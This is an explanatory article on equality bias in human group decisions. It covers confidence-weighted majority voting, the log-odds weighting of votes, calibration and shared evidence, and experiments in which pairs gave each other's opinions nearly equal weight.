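# Equality bias in group decisions: do groups give confident and unconfident members too equal a say?

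## What equality bias means

Equality bias is the tendency of people making a decision together to give one another more equal influence than would produce the most accurate decisions. When members disagree, the group usually does best to lean towards whoever is more likely to be right. Psychologists study how far people do this, mainly in pairs and small groups answering questions that have a right answer, such as which of two images had the stronger contrast.

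Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give the example of three students judging whether a criminal suspect is guilty. The first student is 76% sure the suspect is innocent. The other two think the suspect is guilty, but each is only 51% sure. A majority vote counts all three votes equally, regardless of confidence, so the verdict is guilty by two to one.

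That verdict is probably wrong. If all three students judged their own chances of being right accurately and reached their views separately, there is about a 75% chance that the suspect is innocent. The other two students are each close to guessing, so together they lower the first student's 76% by less than two points.

The optimal rule here is the confidence-weighted majority vote, which weights each vote by the log odds of its stated confidence (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). It gives the first student nearly thirty times the weight of either of the others, enough to outvote them both. Biologists who study animal groups call this a submajority decision, meaning one that fewer than half the members carry because they are confident enough. Meyen and colleagues found that real groups of three fell between this rule and a simple majority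 vote. They listened more to confident members than to unconfident ones, but a doubtful majority could still overrule a confident member when it should not have.

### Votes, confidence and competence

In this literature, a vote is one member's own choice between the options, made before the others can influence it. The first student's vote is "innocent" whatever the group later decides.

Confidence is a member's estimate of the probability that his or her answer on this occasion is correct. With two options it runs from 50% to 100%, because anyone who gave an answer a 40% chance of being right should switch to the other, which would have a 60% chance. Confidence in a single answer is easy to confuse with a person's stable tendency to sound sure about nearly everything, which Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) call trait confidence in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic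 decision outcomes and confidence matching*. Trait confidence goes along with ability to some extent, but a partner who habitually says 90% may dominate joint decisions without being right more often.

Competence is how often a member is right over many occasions. A doctor who gets 85 diagnoses out of 100 right has a competence of 85%. In experiments on perception, researchers measure competence as sensitivity, which is how steeply a person's answers change with the strength of a signal. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes a typical task, where two people each judge differences in contrast between briefly shown images. When there is no difference, everybody guesses. As the difference grows, a sensitive observer soon gets almost every trial right, while a less sensitive one needs a much larger difference to do as well. On a graph of answers against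 signal strength, the more sensitive observer's curve is steeper, which researchers usually take to mean that this observer's perception is less noisy.

Stated confidence is useful to a group only if it is related to how often people are right. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the standard example, given by Bang and Frith (2017) in *Making better decisions in groups*, a calibrated person who reports a 70% chance of being right is right 70% of the time. Many people are poorly calibrated, with too much confidence on hard problems and too little on easy ones.

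Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be of little use to a group. Suppose someone is right on 70% of all questions and says "70%" every time. Their stated confidence is accurate, but it is the same for their right and wrong answers. This person lacks resolution, which Bang and Frith define as the extent to which high and low confidence separate correct beliefs from incorrect ones. A group needs resolution to judge when to trust the same member more on one question than on another.

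The last term, independence, means that, given the true answer, knowing whether one member is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Meyen and colleagues give the example of radiologists whose judgments are not independent because they all read the same X-ray. The quality of the image affects all of their judgments, and in the worst case their opinions together contain no more information than one opinion alone.

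Keeping the members apart doesn't solve this. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who heard the same misleading witness, or sat in the same hot and noisy room, will still tend to err together. *Individual Confidence-Weighting and Group Decision-Making* (Marshall, Brown and Radford, 2017), however, argues that several observers of one stimulus can still supply independent observations, because each observer's perception adds its own noise. The first view fits when mistakes come from the shared evidence, such as a blurred X-ray that misleads every radiologist who looks at it, and the second fits when they come from individual observers, such as one radiologist's lapse of attention.

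### Two claims under one name

The term comes from Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), who used it in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* to describe pairs whose members gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight however much they differed in competence. Meyen and colleagues applied the idea to confidence-weighted voting, comparing the weight a group gives to confident and unconfident votes with the weight those votes deserve. They describe their approach as conceptually similar to the earlier one but technically different.

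The term "equality bias" now covers two claims, and a person could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that groups neglect lasting differences in competence. Mahmoodi and colleagues write that people behave "as if they are as good or as bad as their partner". Bang and Frith also use the term in this sense, for a bias in small groups towards treating everyone as equal in ability. The second claim is that groups make too little use of differences in confidence on the particular question they are deciding.

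They can differ in a quiz like the one that Örnólfsson, Ahrens and colleagues (2026) gave to groups of three in Denmark for *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making*. Players judge which of two European countries has the larger population, or which of two places in Copenhagen is closer to the city centre. Suppose two players, Anna and Bo, answer 80 questions on countries and 20 on Copenhagen. Anna gets 85% of the country questions right and 60% of the Copenhagen ones, or 80% overall. Bo, who used to drive a taxi in Copenhagen, gets 60% of the country questions right and 95% of the Copenhagen ones, or 67% overall.

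Anna is clearly the more competent player overall, but on a question about Copenhagen, Bo should be more confident and Anna should defer. If both know how good they are on each topic, Bo will report 95% confidence and Anna 60%, and both will be well calibrated. The *Jury Theorems* entry describes a person's general competence as an average of many specific competences, each of which holds under particular facts, so someone with a modest average can still excel on some questions.

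Here is how the pair would score under three ways of settling their disagreements. Giving two people who disagree equal weight amounts to tossing a coin.

| How Anna and Bo settle a disagreement | Countries (80 questions) | Copenhagen (20 questions) | Whole quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 72.5% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Always follow Anna, who is more competent overall | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Follow whoever is more confident on the question | 85% | 95% | 87% |

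When the pair tosses a coin, it ignores everything it could know about who is better, and does worse than Anna would alone. Always following Anna corrects the neglect of competence and gains 6.5 points, but this only brings the pair up to Anna's level. Letting Bo win the arguments about Copenhagen gains another 7 points. A pair can therefore correct the first kind of equality bias and still lose a good deal to the second.

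The example also shows how overall scores can mislead anyone measuring the bias. The pair would be right to let Bo win every argument about Copenhagen, but an observer who knew only that the two scored 80% and 67% overall might conclude that Bo had too much influence for such a mediocre player.

The weaker member may be the better guide on a given occasion because of specialist knowledge, but also because they happen to have better information. Marshall and colleagues distinguish differences in decision-making ability from differences in the information individuals happen to have, and they note that among animals that post sentinels, a sentinel's reliability may depend on how high it sits. A lookout with poor eyesight at the top of a tree can be a better source than one with good eyesight near the ground. Similarly, in a laboratory task, the more sensitive observer might blink and miss something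 that the less sensitive one sees.

One kind of equality is harmless, as a model of group discussion by Örnólfsson and colleagues shows. In the model, each member multiplies every member's confidence, expressed in log odds, by some factor and adds up the results. If everyone's stated confidence is accurate, the ideal is to use the same factor for everybody, so Anna should treat a 95% from Bo just as she would treat a 95% of her own. This is very different from counting votes equally, because if Bo is 95% confident and Anna is 60% confident, Bo has about seven times Anna's influence. When stated confidence is inaccurate, the reason for using a common factor no longer holds. If Bo's answers at "95%" turned out to be right only 70% of the time, Anna should treat a "95%" from Bo as 70%.

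Equality bias is the error of spreading influence too evenly. Groups can also spread it too unevenly or give it to the wrong people. Bang and Frith describe groups that mistake the most talkative member for an expert, or that ignore a woman's opinion until a man repeats it. A remedy for one error may well worsen the other. Urging a committee to defer more to its most confident member, for example, would help only if that member's confidence were justified.

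### Accuracy as the benchmark

A group shows equality bias when it gives its members more equal influence than they would have under a stated optimal rule, where "optimal" means most accurate. "Bias" here means a departure from that benchmark, not prejudice or irrationality as in everyday speech. Meyen and colleagues present their own measures of the departure as descriptive and warn against reading them as judgments about how groups should behave.

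One reason for that caution is that the benchmark applies only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group decides, such as whether the suspect committed the crime. The question of where three friends should have dinner probably has no such answer, so they lose no accuracy if they split the choice evenly.

People also care about more than accuracy when they decide. Marshall and colleagues point out that maximising accuracy makes sense when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and often they aren't. An animal that fails to notice a predator suffers far more than one that flees from nothing. Similarly, a court may regard convicting the innocent as worse than acquitting the guilty.

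The benchmark may also assume knowledge that the members don't have. An experimenter can work out the ideal weights afterwards by counting each person's correct answers over hundreds of trials, but the members may have just met. Bang and Frith observe that ability is hard to judge without earlier dealings or immediate feedback. A group with no idea who is better has little reason to treat its members differently, so its weights may be sensible given what it knew, even if they are far from the experimenter's ideal. A measured departure from that ideal shows that the group lost accuracy, but showing that the members could have avoided the loss takes further evidence.

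Finally, some people defend equal influence on grounds of fairness. The *Jury Theorems* entry contrasts the epistemic view, which judges a decision only by whether it is correct, with procedural views, which give weight to the right to take part. One procedural view rests on a democratic right to an equal opportunity for influence. The philosopher David Estlund argues differently. He accepts that some citizens are more competent than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so people excluded from a decision could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. A group that shares influence equally for reasons like these still shows equality bias in the technical sense, though it may have decided to accept the loss of accuracy.

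Much of the conflict between fairness and accuracy goes away once equal voice is separated from equal weight. Mahmoodi and colleagues open their paper with the common belief that everyone deserves an equal say in a debate, and call it potentially damaging. "Say" can mean a chance to speak and be heard, or a share in determining the outcome. Their study measured the second, the weight that people gave to a partner's opinion relative to their own, so its results are not an argument against letting everyone speak.

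If anything, weighting opinions by confidence depends on giving everyone an equal voice. The students can only give the first student's 76% the weight it deserves if that student gets to report it, and they can't know in advance who will have the strong evidence. Bang and Frith mention plane crashes and surgical errors in which junior staff didn't raise valid concerns, or raised them and were ignored by senior colleagues. A chair can give everyone an equal voice by asking each person for an answer and how sure they are of it. The group can then give one well-founded opinion more weight than two guesses.

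## How votes should be weighted

How much weight a vote deserves depends on how odds combine. Someone who is 75% sure of an answer puts the odds of being right at 3 to 1. Meyen and colleagues gave groups a task that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each member watched a short run of red and blue disks and judged whether it came from a fair coin, which produces red 50% of the time, or a biased one, which produces red 60% of the time. Each coin was equally likely to be used.

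A red disk is 1.2 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one (0.6 divided by 0.5), and a blue disk is 0.8 times as likely. Someone who sees four reds and a blue can multiply four 1.2s and one 0.8 to get odds of about 1.66 to 1 in favour of the biased coin, or 62% confidence. If a partner watches a different run from the same coin and sees five reds, the partner's odds are 2.49 to 1, or 71% confidence. Together they have seen nine reds and a blue, which gives odds of 4.13 to 1, the product of 1.66 and 2.49. The partners can therefore reach the right joint confidence, 80%, by converting their individual confidence to odds and multiplying, without telling each other which disks they saw.

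The same calculation works for any question with two possible answers, provided that both were equally likely at the start, the members' evidence is independent and their confidence is accurate. Take the odds of everyone who chose the first answer and multiply them together, then divide by the odds of everyone who chose the second. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and the division into subtraction, so a vote cast with confidence c has the weight

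w = ln( c / (1 − c) )

The group adds up the weights on each side and adopts the answer with the larger total. If S is the difference between the two totals, the group's confidence in its decision should be

group confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

| Confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A pure guess has no weight, and weights rise so steeply near certainty that one vote at 99% confidence outweighs eleven at 60%. At 100% the weight is infinite, so Meyen and colleagues adopted the convention that one certain member makes the group certain, while two certain members who disagree cancel out.

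For the three students judging the suspect, the vote for innocence at 76% has a weight of 1.15, and the two votes for guilt at 51% have weights of 0.04 each. Subtracting the two guilt weights from the innocence weight gives 1.07, which the second formula converts to 75% confidence that the suspect is innocent.

The other two students could outweigh the first without being very sure. At 64% confidence each, they would almost exactly balance the first student. At 70% each, their weights would add up to 1.69, and the group should side with them, though with only 63% confidence. The highest-confidence rule, which adopts the most confident member's answer, would still follow the first student and be wrong more often than right.

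### Where the rule comes from

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the log-odds weights for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to find the right course, such as three department heads who manage a firm. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley had proved the same theorem in 1979. His result appears in Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, with a note that he later learned the mathematics was already known in pattern recognition and the theory of automata. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, presented the theorem as a corollary of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

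*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) proves this by considering every possible pattern of votes. A group's overall accuracy is an average over these patterns, so a rule that chooses the more probable answer given each pattern has the highest overall accuracy. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers comes down to comparing the two sums of log odds.

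Each person's weight depends only on their own accuracy, so it stays the same if others join, leave or improve. Grofman and colleagues found this quite counterintuitive, because a person's power over the outcome can still change completely. In one of their examples, three people have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, and the best rule is to let the third decide alone. If the first improves to 65%, the best rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. The third person's weight hasn't changed, but the other two together now outweigh it.

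### Why a pair should follow its more confident member

The rule is much simpler for two people. When they disagree, they should choose the more confident partner's answer, because weight always rises with confidence. If Bo is 95% sure of an answer about Copenhagen and Anna is 60% sure of the opposite, the odds that Bo is right are 19 divided by 1.5, so the pair should go with his answer and be 93% confident. If Anna had agreed with him, they should have been 97% confident.

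The logarithms therefore affect how sure a pair should be, but not what it should decide. If the pair gave Bo's vote only 1.1 times the weight of Anna's, instead of about seven times, it would treat the two far too equally but still choose Bo's answer. The choice also stays the same if the pair flattens its weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, as the equality parameter in Meyen and colleagues' model describes. The choice gets worse only when the weights become completely equal or the partners get their order wrong.

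This is one reason Meyen and colleagues studied groups of three. In a trio, two moderately confident people can rightly overrule a more confident one, so the sizes of the weights matter as well as their order.

### What equal weights cost

The accuracy a group loses by counting votes equally depends on how much its members differ in competence. Suppose two members of a trio are each right 60% of the time and the third is right more often. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each member's confidence stays the same from question to question, so that a member's confidence and competence are the same number.

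| Accuracy of the best member | Majority vote | Optimal weighting | Cost of equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 64.8% | none |
| 65% | 67.2% | 67.2% | none |
| 70% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 0.4 points |
| 80% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 5.6 points |
| 90% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 10.8 points |

In the bottom row, a majority vote is right when the best member and at least one other are right (75.6% of the time), or when the best member is wrong and both others are right (3.6%). Under the optimal rule, the best member decides alone, because a weight of 2.20 exceeds the others' combined 0.81. Majority voting makes about twice as many mistakes as this rule. If the best member is right 70% of the time, the weights are 0.85 and 0.81, so that person still decides alone under the optimal rule, but the rule is barely more accurate than a majority vote.

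The changeover comes at about 69%. Below that, any two members together outweigh the third, so a majority vote is optimal even though the members aren't equally good. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan give the same condition in *Are Two Better than One?* for a majority of three to beat its best member.

Weights can differ greatly from the log odds without making the group less accurate, because they affect the decision only by determining which combinations of members can win. Shapley and Grofman show this with a group of five whose accuracies are 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. The group is right 90% of the time if one of the best members decides alone, 87.7% with a majority vote, and 92.7% with the optimal rule. That rule follows the two best members when they agree and otherwise follows the majority of the other three.

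The log odds give each of the best members more than five times the weight of each of the others. But weights in a ratio of three to one produce the same decisions, and so do the much more equal weights of 26 and 16. A group that spreads influence too evenly loses accuracy only if this lets the wrong side win on some questions. An experimenter who finds that a group's weights are too equal still has to check whether they changed any decisions.

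Unequal weights also seem to matter less in large groups. Grofman and colleagues mentioned unpublished work suggesting that, as groups grow, optimal weights improve little on a simple majority. In *One person, one weight*, Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022) simulated large groups with various distributions of skill and found that optimal weighting almost always picked the same answer as a majority vote. Both results apply to members who judge independently and are weighted by competence. Equal weighting can most clearly reduce accuracy in a small group with one member who is much better than the rest.

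### Weighting each answer or each person

In the original theorems, each person's vote has a fixed weight based on competence. Meyen and colleagues instead base the weight on the confidence of each answer, which can make a large difference. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, point out that a vote for a proposal looks the same whether the voter gives it a 99% or a 51% chance of being right. They prove that even the best weighted vote is generally worse than combining the members' probabilities directly. The two methods are equivalent only if each person's probability for an option can take at most two values, as when someone is always 70% sure of one answer or the other.

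The advantage is easy to see when group members are equally competent. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, describe someone who is 60% sure on two thirds of questions and 90% sure on the rest. If both figures are accurate, this person is right 70% of the time. The table compares three such people with trios who reach the same 70% in other ways. It assumes that the questions each member is sure about are unrelated to those the others are sure about.

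| How each member reaches 70% accuracy | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% sure | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 60% sure on two thirds of questions, 90% on the rest | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| Certain on 40% of questions, guessing on the rest | 78.4% | 89.2% |

Weighting by competence would give everyone's vote equal weight in all three groups, and so miss the whole gain from weighting by confidence. In the last group, the confidence-weighted vote can be wrong only when all three members are guessing, and then it is right half the time. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues prove that, for a given individual accuracy, a group of independent members does worst when nobody can tell their good answers from their bad ones (the first row) and best when everybody either knows the answer or is purely guessing (the last row).

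### When stated confidence is wrong

These gains depend on calibration. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues call perfect calibration "a very strong assumption". If someone is right only 70% of the time when they report 90% confidence, their vote should have a weight of 0.85, not 2.20.

That can reverse a decision. Suppose two others oppose this person, and each is 65% sure and well calibrated. Their weights add up to 1.24. The 90% vote easily outweighs them if taken at face value, but it loses when weighted properly, and the two opponents are right about 60% of the time. An unweighted majority vote would be optimal here. If a group had learned to discount this colleague's "90%", anyone who calculated the ideal weights from stated confidence would think the group biased towards equality, even though it would make better decisions than those weights would produce.

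However, overconfidence doesn't always call for more equal weights. Suppose all three members overstate their log odds by the same factor, so that a member who says 90% is right 70% of the time and one who says 65% is right about 56% of the time. Every weight shrinks in the same proportion, so the confident member still outvotes the other two, and should. The group will be too sure of its decision, but the decision won't change. Overconfidence becomes a problem for the decision when some people exaggerate more than others, or when people exaggerate more at some levels of confidence than at others. Exaggeration is especially risky at the top of the scale, where the weights rise steeply. If a stated 99% is really worth 90%, it should outweigh five votes at 60%, not eleven.

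One remedy is to record how often each member's "90%" answers are right, and use that figure in place of the stated one. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues do something similar when they measure how well people distinguish their good answers from their bad ones. Keeping such records requires knowing the correct answers, and groups often don't know them.

Members' competence can sometimes be estimated from how often they agree with the majority. In a group of independent members who are right more often than not, better members agree with the majority more often. Grofman and colleagues report a result by Scott Feld that sets approximate weights according to how far each person's rate of agreement exceeds 50%. Shapley and Grofman add that Nicholas Miller used the technique to combine many students' exam answers into a single set, which scored well above the class average. But the method would fail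 badly if most of the group shared a misconception, because the people who agreed with the misconception most often would look like the experts.

### Base rates and shared evidence

The rule also assumes that both answers were equally likely before anyone looked at the evidence. Nitzan and Paroush show that when each person has a fixed competence, the group can relax this assumption by adding the log odds of the starting probability, as if it were one more vote. The starting probability can make advice pointless. If it is 93%, three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time cannot overturn the answer it favors, even if they are unanimous. Another term allows for unequal stakes. If convicting an innocent person is more than three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a group that is 75% sure of guilt should acquit.

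Confidence needs more care because it may already reflect the starting probability. For example, a disease might affect 10% of patients. Two doctors each run a different test on the same patient, and each concludes there is a 30% chance of disease. Both therefore vote "no disease" with 70% confidence, and the simple rule makes the pair 84% sure the patient is well.

In fact the patient is probably ill. The odds of disease began at 1 to 9, and each test alone raised them to 3 to 7, an increase of nearly four times. Two such independent increases bring the odds to about 1.65 to 1, which is a 62% chance of disease. The simple rule was wrong because it counted the rarity of the disease twice, once in each doctor's estimate. The formula that Ben-Yashar and Danziger use avoids this by dividing the shared starting odds out of each person's estimate, so that the group can count them once.

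Any other evidence the members share causes the same problem. Psychologists call it a "hidden profile" when the evidence that everyone has favours the wrong option and the evidence for the right one is scattered among the members. Suppose three managers are deciding which of two suppliers is more reliable. All have read the same report, which favours supplier A by 4 to 1. Each has also found a separate fact that favours supplier B by 2 to 1.

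Each manager combines the report with their own fact and gets odds of 2 to 1 for A, so all three vote for A with 67% confidence. The confidence-weighted majority vote multiplies their odds to get 8 to 1, which makes the group 89% sure of A. But this counts the report three times, and it should count only once. The report favours A by 4 to 1 and each of the three separate facts favours B by 2 to 1, so the combined odds are 2 to 1 for B.

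All three managers are perfectly calibrated, given what they know, and they vote identically, so changing how equally their votes are weighted can't help. If they knew how strongly the report had influenced each of them, they could divide out its influence, as the doctors could with the base rate. Otherwise they have to tell one another what they found. Exchanging confidence was enough for the partners watching coins only because they had no disks in common.

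Votes also become dependent when people copy one another. Grofman and colleagues describe a result by Guillermo Owen about a group with an opinion leader, in which everyone is right 60% of the time when judging alone. The others sometimes copy the leader and otherwise judge for themselves. If they copy a fifth of the time, a large group voting by majority is no more accurate than its leader. When the leader is right, about 68% of the others vote correctly, but when the leader is wrong, only 48% do, so the majority is wrong too. If they copy half the time, a follower's vote for the leader's answer should have a weight of about 0.13, instead of the 0.41 it would have if followers never copied.

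For numerical estimates, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent experts a panel is worth. For J experts with correlation ρ between any two, the number is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, three experts are worth one and a half independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two. For votes, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting people into blocs that are roughly independent of one another, finding the best rule within each bloc, and treating each bloc as a single voter.

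Dependence can also make unanimity a bad sign. Shapley and Grofman imagine an opponent who deceives exactly one of three voters, though nobody knows which. The deceived voter is certain to be wrong, and the other two are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. A two-to-one majority is likely to be right, but if all three agree, they must be wrong. Weighted voting with positive weights cannot correct for this, because it always accepts a unanimous verdict.

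Shared evidence often means that a majority deserves less weight than its members' confidence suggests. Two students who are each 70% sure of a suspect's guilt should overrule one who is 76% sure of innocence, provided that they reached their views independently. If both rely on the same witness and nothing else, their votes together are worth only one vote at 70%. The group should then follow the student who is 76% sure, whose vote has a log-odds weight of 1.15 against their 0.85.

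## How pairs weigh each other's opinions

Mahmoodi and colleagues, who coined the term equality bias, recruited 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China and gave each pair 256 trials of a visual task. Each trial had two brief displays, one after the other, and one of them contained a faint target. Pacific Standard's *There’s a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight* describes two displays of six circles, in which one circle was slightly darker than the others.

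A screen separated the two partners. Each man privately answered "first" or "second" and reported how confident he was, according to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), which carries University College London's press release. When the two disagreed, the experimenters picked one at random as arbitrator to make the joint decision. Both then learned who had been right, according to The NESS (2015), a science blog.

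The arbitrator makes this design more informative than a discussion would be. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* recounts earlier experiments in which partners negotiated their disagreements and very unequal pairs failed to beat their better member. A poor joint decision after a negotiation could mean that the better member gave in too easily or that the weaker one pushed too hard. When one man decides alone, the experimenter can see which happened. Because the arbitrator is chosen at random, both men face the same mix of disagreements over a long session.

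### How often partners gave way

When partners disagreed, the better member was right about 70% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so the weaker member was right the other 30%. That is worse than guessing only because it leaves out the trials on which the two agreed. If one man is right on 80% of all trials and the other on 63%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 42% of trials, and the better man will be right on about 70% of those.

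As arbitrators, the better members adopted their partner's answer more than 40% of the time, while the weaker members did so only about 50% of the time. Since the weaker members were wrong in most disagreements, they seem to have been too stubborn and the better members too accommodating.

The press release says that if the better members were right 70% of the time, the "logical choice" was to go with their partner 30% of the time. This is wrong if the arbitrator knows only who is usually right. Suppose he yields on a random 30 out of 100 disagreements. He is right on 70% of the 70 where he keeps his own answer, which gives 49 correct answers, and his partner is right on 30% of the other 30, which gives 9 more. The total is 58, compared with 70 if he never yielded.

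| How often the better member yields | Accuracy if yielding ignores confidence | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 70% |
| 30% of disagreements | 58% | 100% |
| 40% | 54% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |

The 30% standard rests on an error that psychologists call probability matching. Someone betting on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time should bet on heads every time, not seven times in ten. By the same reasoning, the weaker member should always have yielded. If the men had ignored confidence, the pairs would have got about 54% of disagreements right when the better member decided and 50% when the weaker one did, little better than chance.

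The last column of the table shows the case where the 30% figure would make sense. An arbitrator who yielded exactly when his partner was right would yield 30% of the time and never make a mistake, but he would have to know the answer already.

Real arbitrators are somewhere between these extremes, because confidence gives them some idea of when the partner is right. How much this changes the benchmark depends on how well confidence predicts who is right. For example, two imaginary pairs have 100 disagreements each. In both pairs, the better member is right on 70 disagreements and more confident than his partner on 60.

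| | Better member more confident (60 disagreements) | Weaker member more confident (40 disagreements) | Always follow the better member | Follow the more confident member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | better member right on 54 | better member right on 16 | 70% | 78% |
| Second pair | better member right on 46 | better member right on 24 | 70% | 62% |

In the first pair, the weaker member is usually right when he is the more confident one, so the better member should yield on 40 out of 100 disagreements, about as often as the men in the experiment did. In the second pair, the weaker member is usually wrong even when he is more confident. The better member should never yield, and yielding on the same 40 disagreements loses the pair 8 points.

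So a yielding rate of 40% might be ideal or a serious mistake, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. The weaker members' 50% is harder to justify, since they should have yielded on 60 disagreements in the first pair and on all 100 in the second. Still, if confidence was unusually informative, even 50% could be about right.

The better member's answer won a little under 60% of disagreements when he was the arbitrator and about 50% when his partner was, an average of about 55%. The right decision on a given disagreement doesn't depend on who arbitrates, so the two rates would have been equal if both men had used the same rule. The difference alone shows that each man leaned slightly towards his own answer.

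### Estimating partner weight

Mahmoodi and colleagues used a measure that took confidence into account to test whether the men gave each other too much or too little influence. They estimated each man's partner weight (γ), the influence he gave his partner's opinion relative to his own, and compared it with the weight that would have produced the most accurate joint decisions.

The logic is easiest to follow if confidence has a sign. Count a rating as positive if the answer was "second" and negative if it was "first". The arbitrator then behaves as though he were working out

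own signed confidence + γ × partner's signed confidence

and answering "second" if the total is positive. When the partners disagree, the two terms pull in opposite directions, so the arbitrator yields if γ times his partner's rating is larger than his own. With a partner weight of 1, he follows whoever is more confident. With a weight of 0.5, he yields only if his partner is more than twice as confident as he is, and with a weight of 2, he yields unless he is more than twice as confident as his partner.

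Suppose Emil and Jonas rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and Emil is the better observer. Here are six disagreements that Emil arbitrated.

| Emil's confidence | Jonas's confidence | Emil should yield if γ is above | Answer Emil chose | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.50 | his own | Emil |
| 4 | 3 | 1.33 | his own | Emil |
| 4 | 5 | 0.80 | Jonas's | Emil |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | Jonas's | Emil |
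| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | Jonas's | Jonas |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | Jonas's | Jonas |

Emil kept his own answer in the first two cases and went with Jonas's in the other four. Any partner weight between 0.80 and 1.33 would produce those choices, so Emil treated Jonas's confidence as worth about as much as his own.

The optimal weight is calculated from the same trials, using the correct answers in place of Emil's choices. With a weight between 0.50 and 0.75, Emil would have yielded only in the last two cases and got all six right. He gave Jonas too much influence and got four right, no more than if he had ignored Jonas completely.

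Suppose Jonas had been the arbitrator on the same six trials. To get them all right, he would have needed to give Emil's opinion a weight between 1.33 and 2. With a weight of 1, he would have made the same six decisions as Emil, including the same two mistakes. Emil would have given Jonas's opinion too much weight and Jonas would have given Emil's too little, even though both men did the same thing.

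Mahmoodi and colleagues found that partners weighted each other's opinions almost equally, so the better members overvalued their partners' judgments and the weaker members undervalued them. Egocentric discounting, the well-known tendency to give advice less weight than its quality deserves, could explain the weaker members' behaviour. It doesn't explain why the better members gave their partners' opinions too much weight, since it would have led them to give those opinions too little.

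Real choices are less consistent than Emil's. People hesitate, press the wrong key or change their minds about what a "3" means, so no single weight reproduces every decision, and the estimate is the weight that fits best. Two men who are right on 80% and 63% of trials would disagree on about 108 of the 256 trials in a session, so each would be the arbitrator on about 54. With so few choices, a man who tends to yield 40% of the time could easily yield 33% or 47% of the time by luck. The averages over all the men are therefore much more reliable than any one man's partner weight.

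### Why the optimal weight isn't always 1

Mahmoodi and colleagues write in their summary that equal weighting is suboptimal whenever group members differ in competence. This is true of votes, but partners with accurate confidence, such as Anna and Bo, should use a partner weight of exactly 1 if they express their confidence in log odds. The weaker partner will more often be the less confident one, so he will lose more of the disagreements.

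Equal weights are a mistake when the ratings don't fully reflect the difference in competence, so that a "4" from Jonas is less reliable than a "4" from Emil. A partner weight below 1 then converts Jonas's ratings to Emil's scale.

For one simple kind of rating, we can calculate how much weight each man should give the other's opinion. Suppose each man rates how strong the signal looked relative to the noise in his own perception. For a target of a given strength, the log odds of being right equal this rating multiplied by a number proportional to the man's sensitivity. The best way to combine the two ratings is therefore to multiply each by the sensitivity of the man who gave it. Emil's optimal partner weight is Jonas's sensitivity divided by Emil's. If Jonas is 70% as sensitive as Emil, Emil should give Jonas's opinion a weight of 0.7, and Jonas should give Emil's a weight of about 1.4.

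This makes the equality bias in these pairs more specific than a failure to notice who is better. The men could have followed the more confident partner on every trial, which is the best rule when both are well calibrated, and still have shown the bias because one partner's confidence was less reliable than it appeared. A single weight also can't correct every fault in someone's ratings. If Jonas's "3" is reliable but his "5" is wildly exaggerated, Emil should trust the "3" and discount the "5". The optimal partner weight is then only the best rule that treats all of Jonas's ratings alike, and the pair could do better than this benchmark by learning how reliable each rating is.

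### Feedback, a wider gap and money

The men got feedback after every trial, so not knowing who was better probably doesn't explain why they weighted each other equally. If one partner is right on 80% of trials and the other on 63%, they would disagree 20 times in about 47 trials. That is enough for the better one to have a 95% chance of having been right more often, with more than 200 trials still to go.

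But they would have had to keep count of each other's results, and they may well not have done so while concentrating on faint circles. In a second experiment, Mahmoodi and colleagues showed both partners a running tally of how well each was performing. The partners still gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight. This is the strongest evidence that the lost accuracy was avoidable, because a man who could see that he was well ahead had good reason to give his partner's opinion less weight.

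From a tally of 80% against 63%, Emil could see that he should trust Jonas less than himself, but not how much less. Whether Jonas's "5" should beat Emil's "4" depends on how often Jonas is right when he reports a "5". The men could have worked this out from the trial-by-trial feedback, but with five levels of confidence they would have had to keep ten separate records, five for each partner. They could reasonably have been expected to move towards the optimum, but not to find it exactly.

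Another possibility is that the gaps were too small to matter. If the optimal weight is 0.9, a man who uses 1 makes only a small error, and correcting it may not be worth the effort. So in another experiment the researchers secretly made the task harder for the less competent member of each pair. This lowered the weight his opinion deserved and should have pushed the partners' weights apart if they were following each other's competence at all, but the bias persisted.

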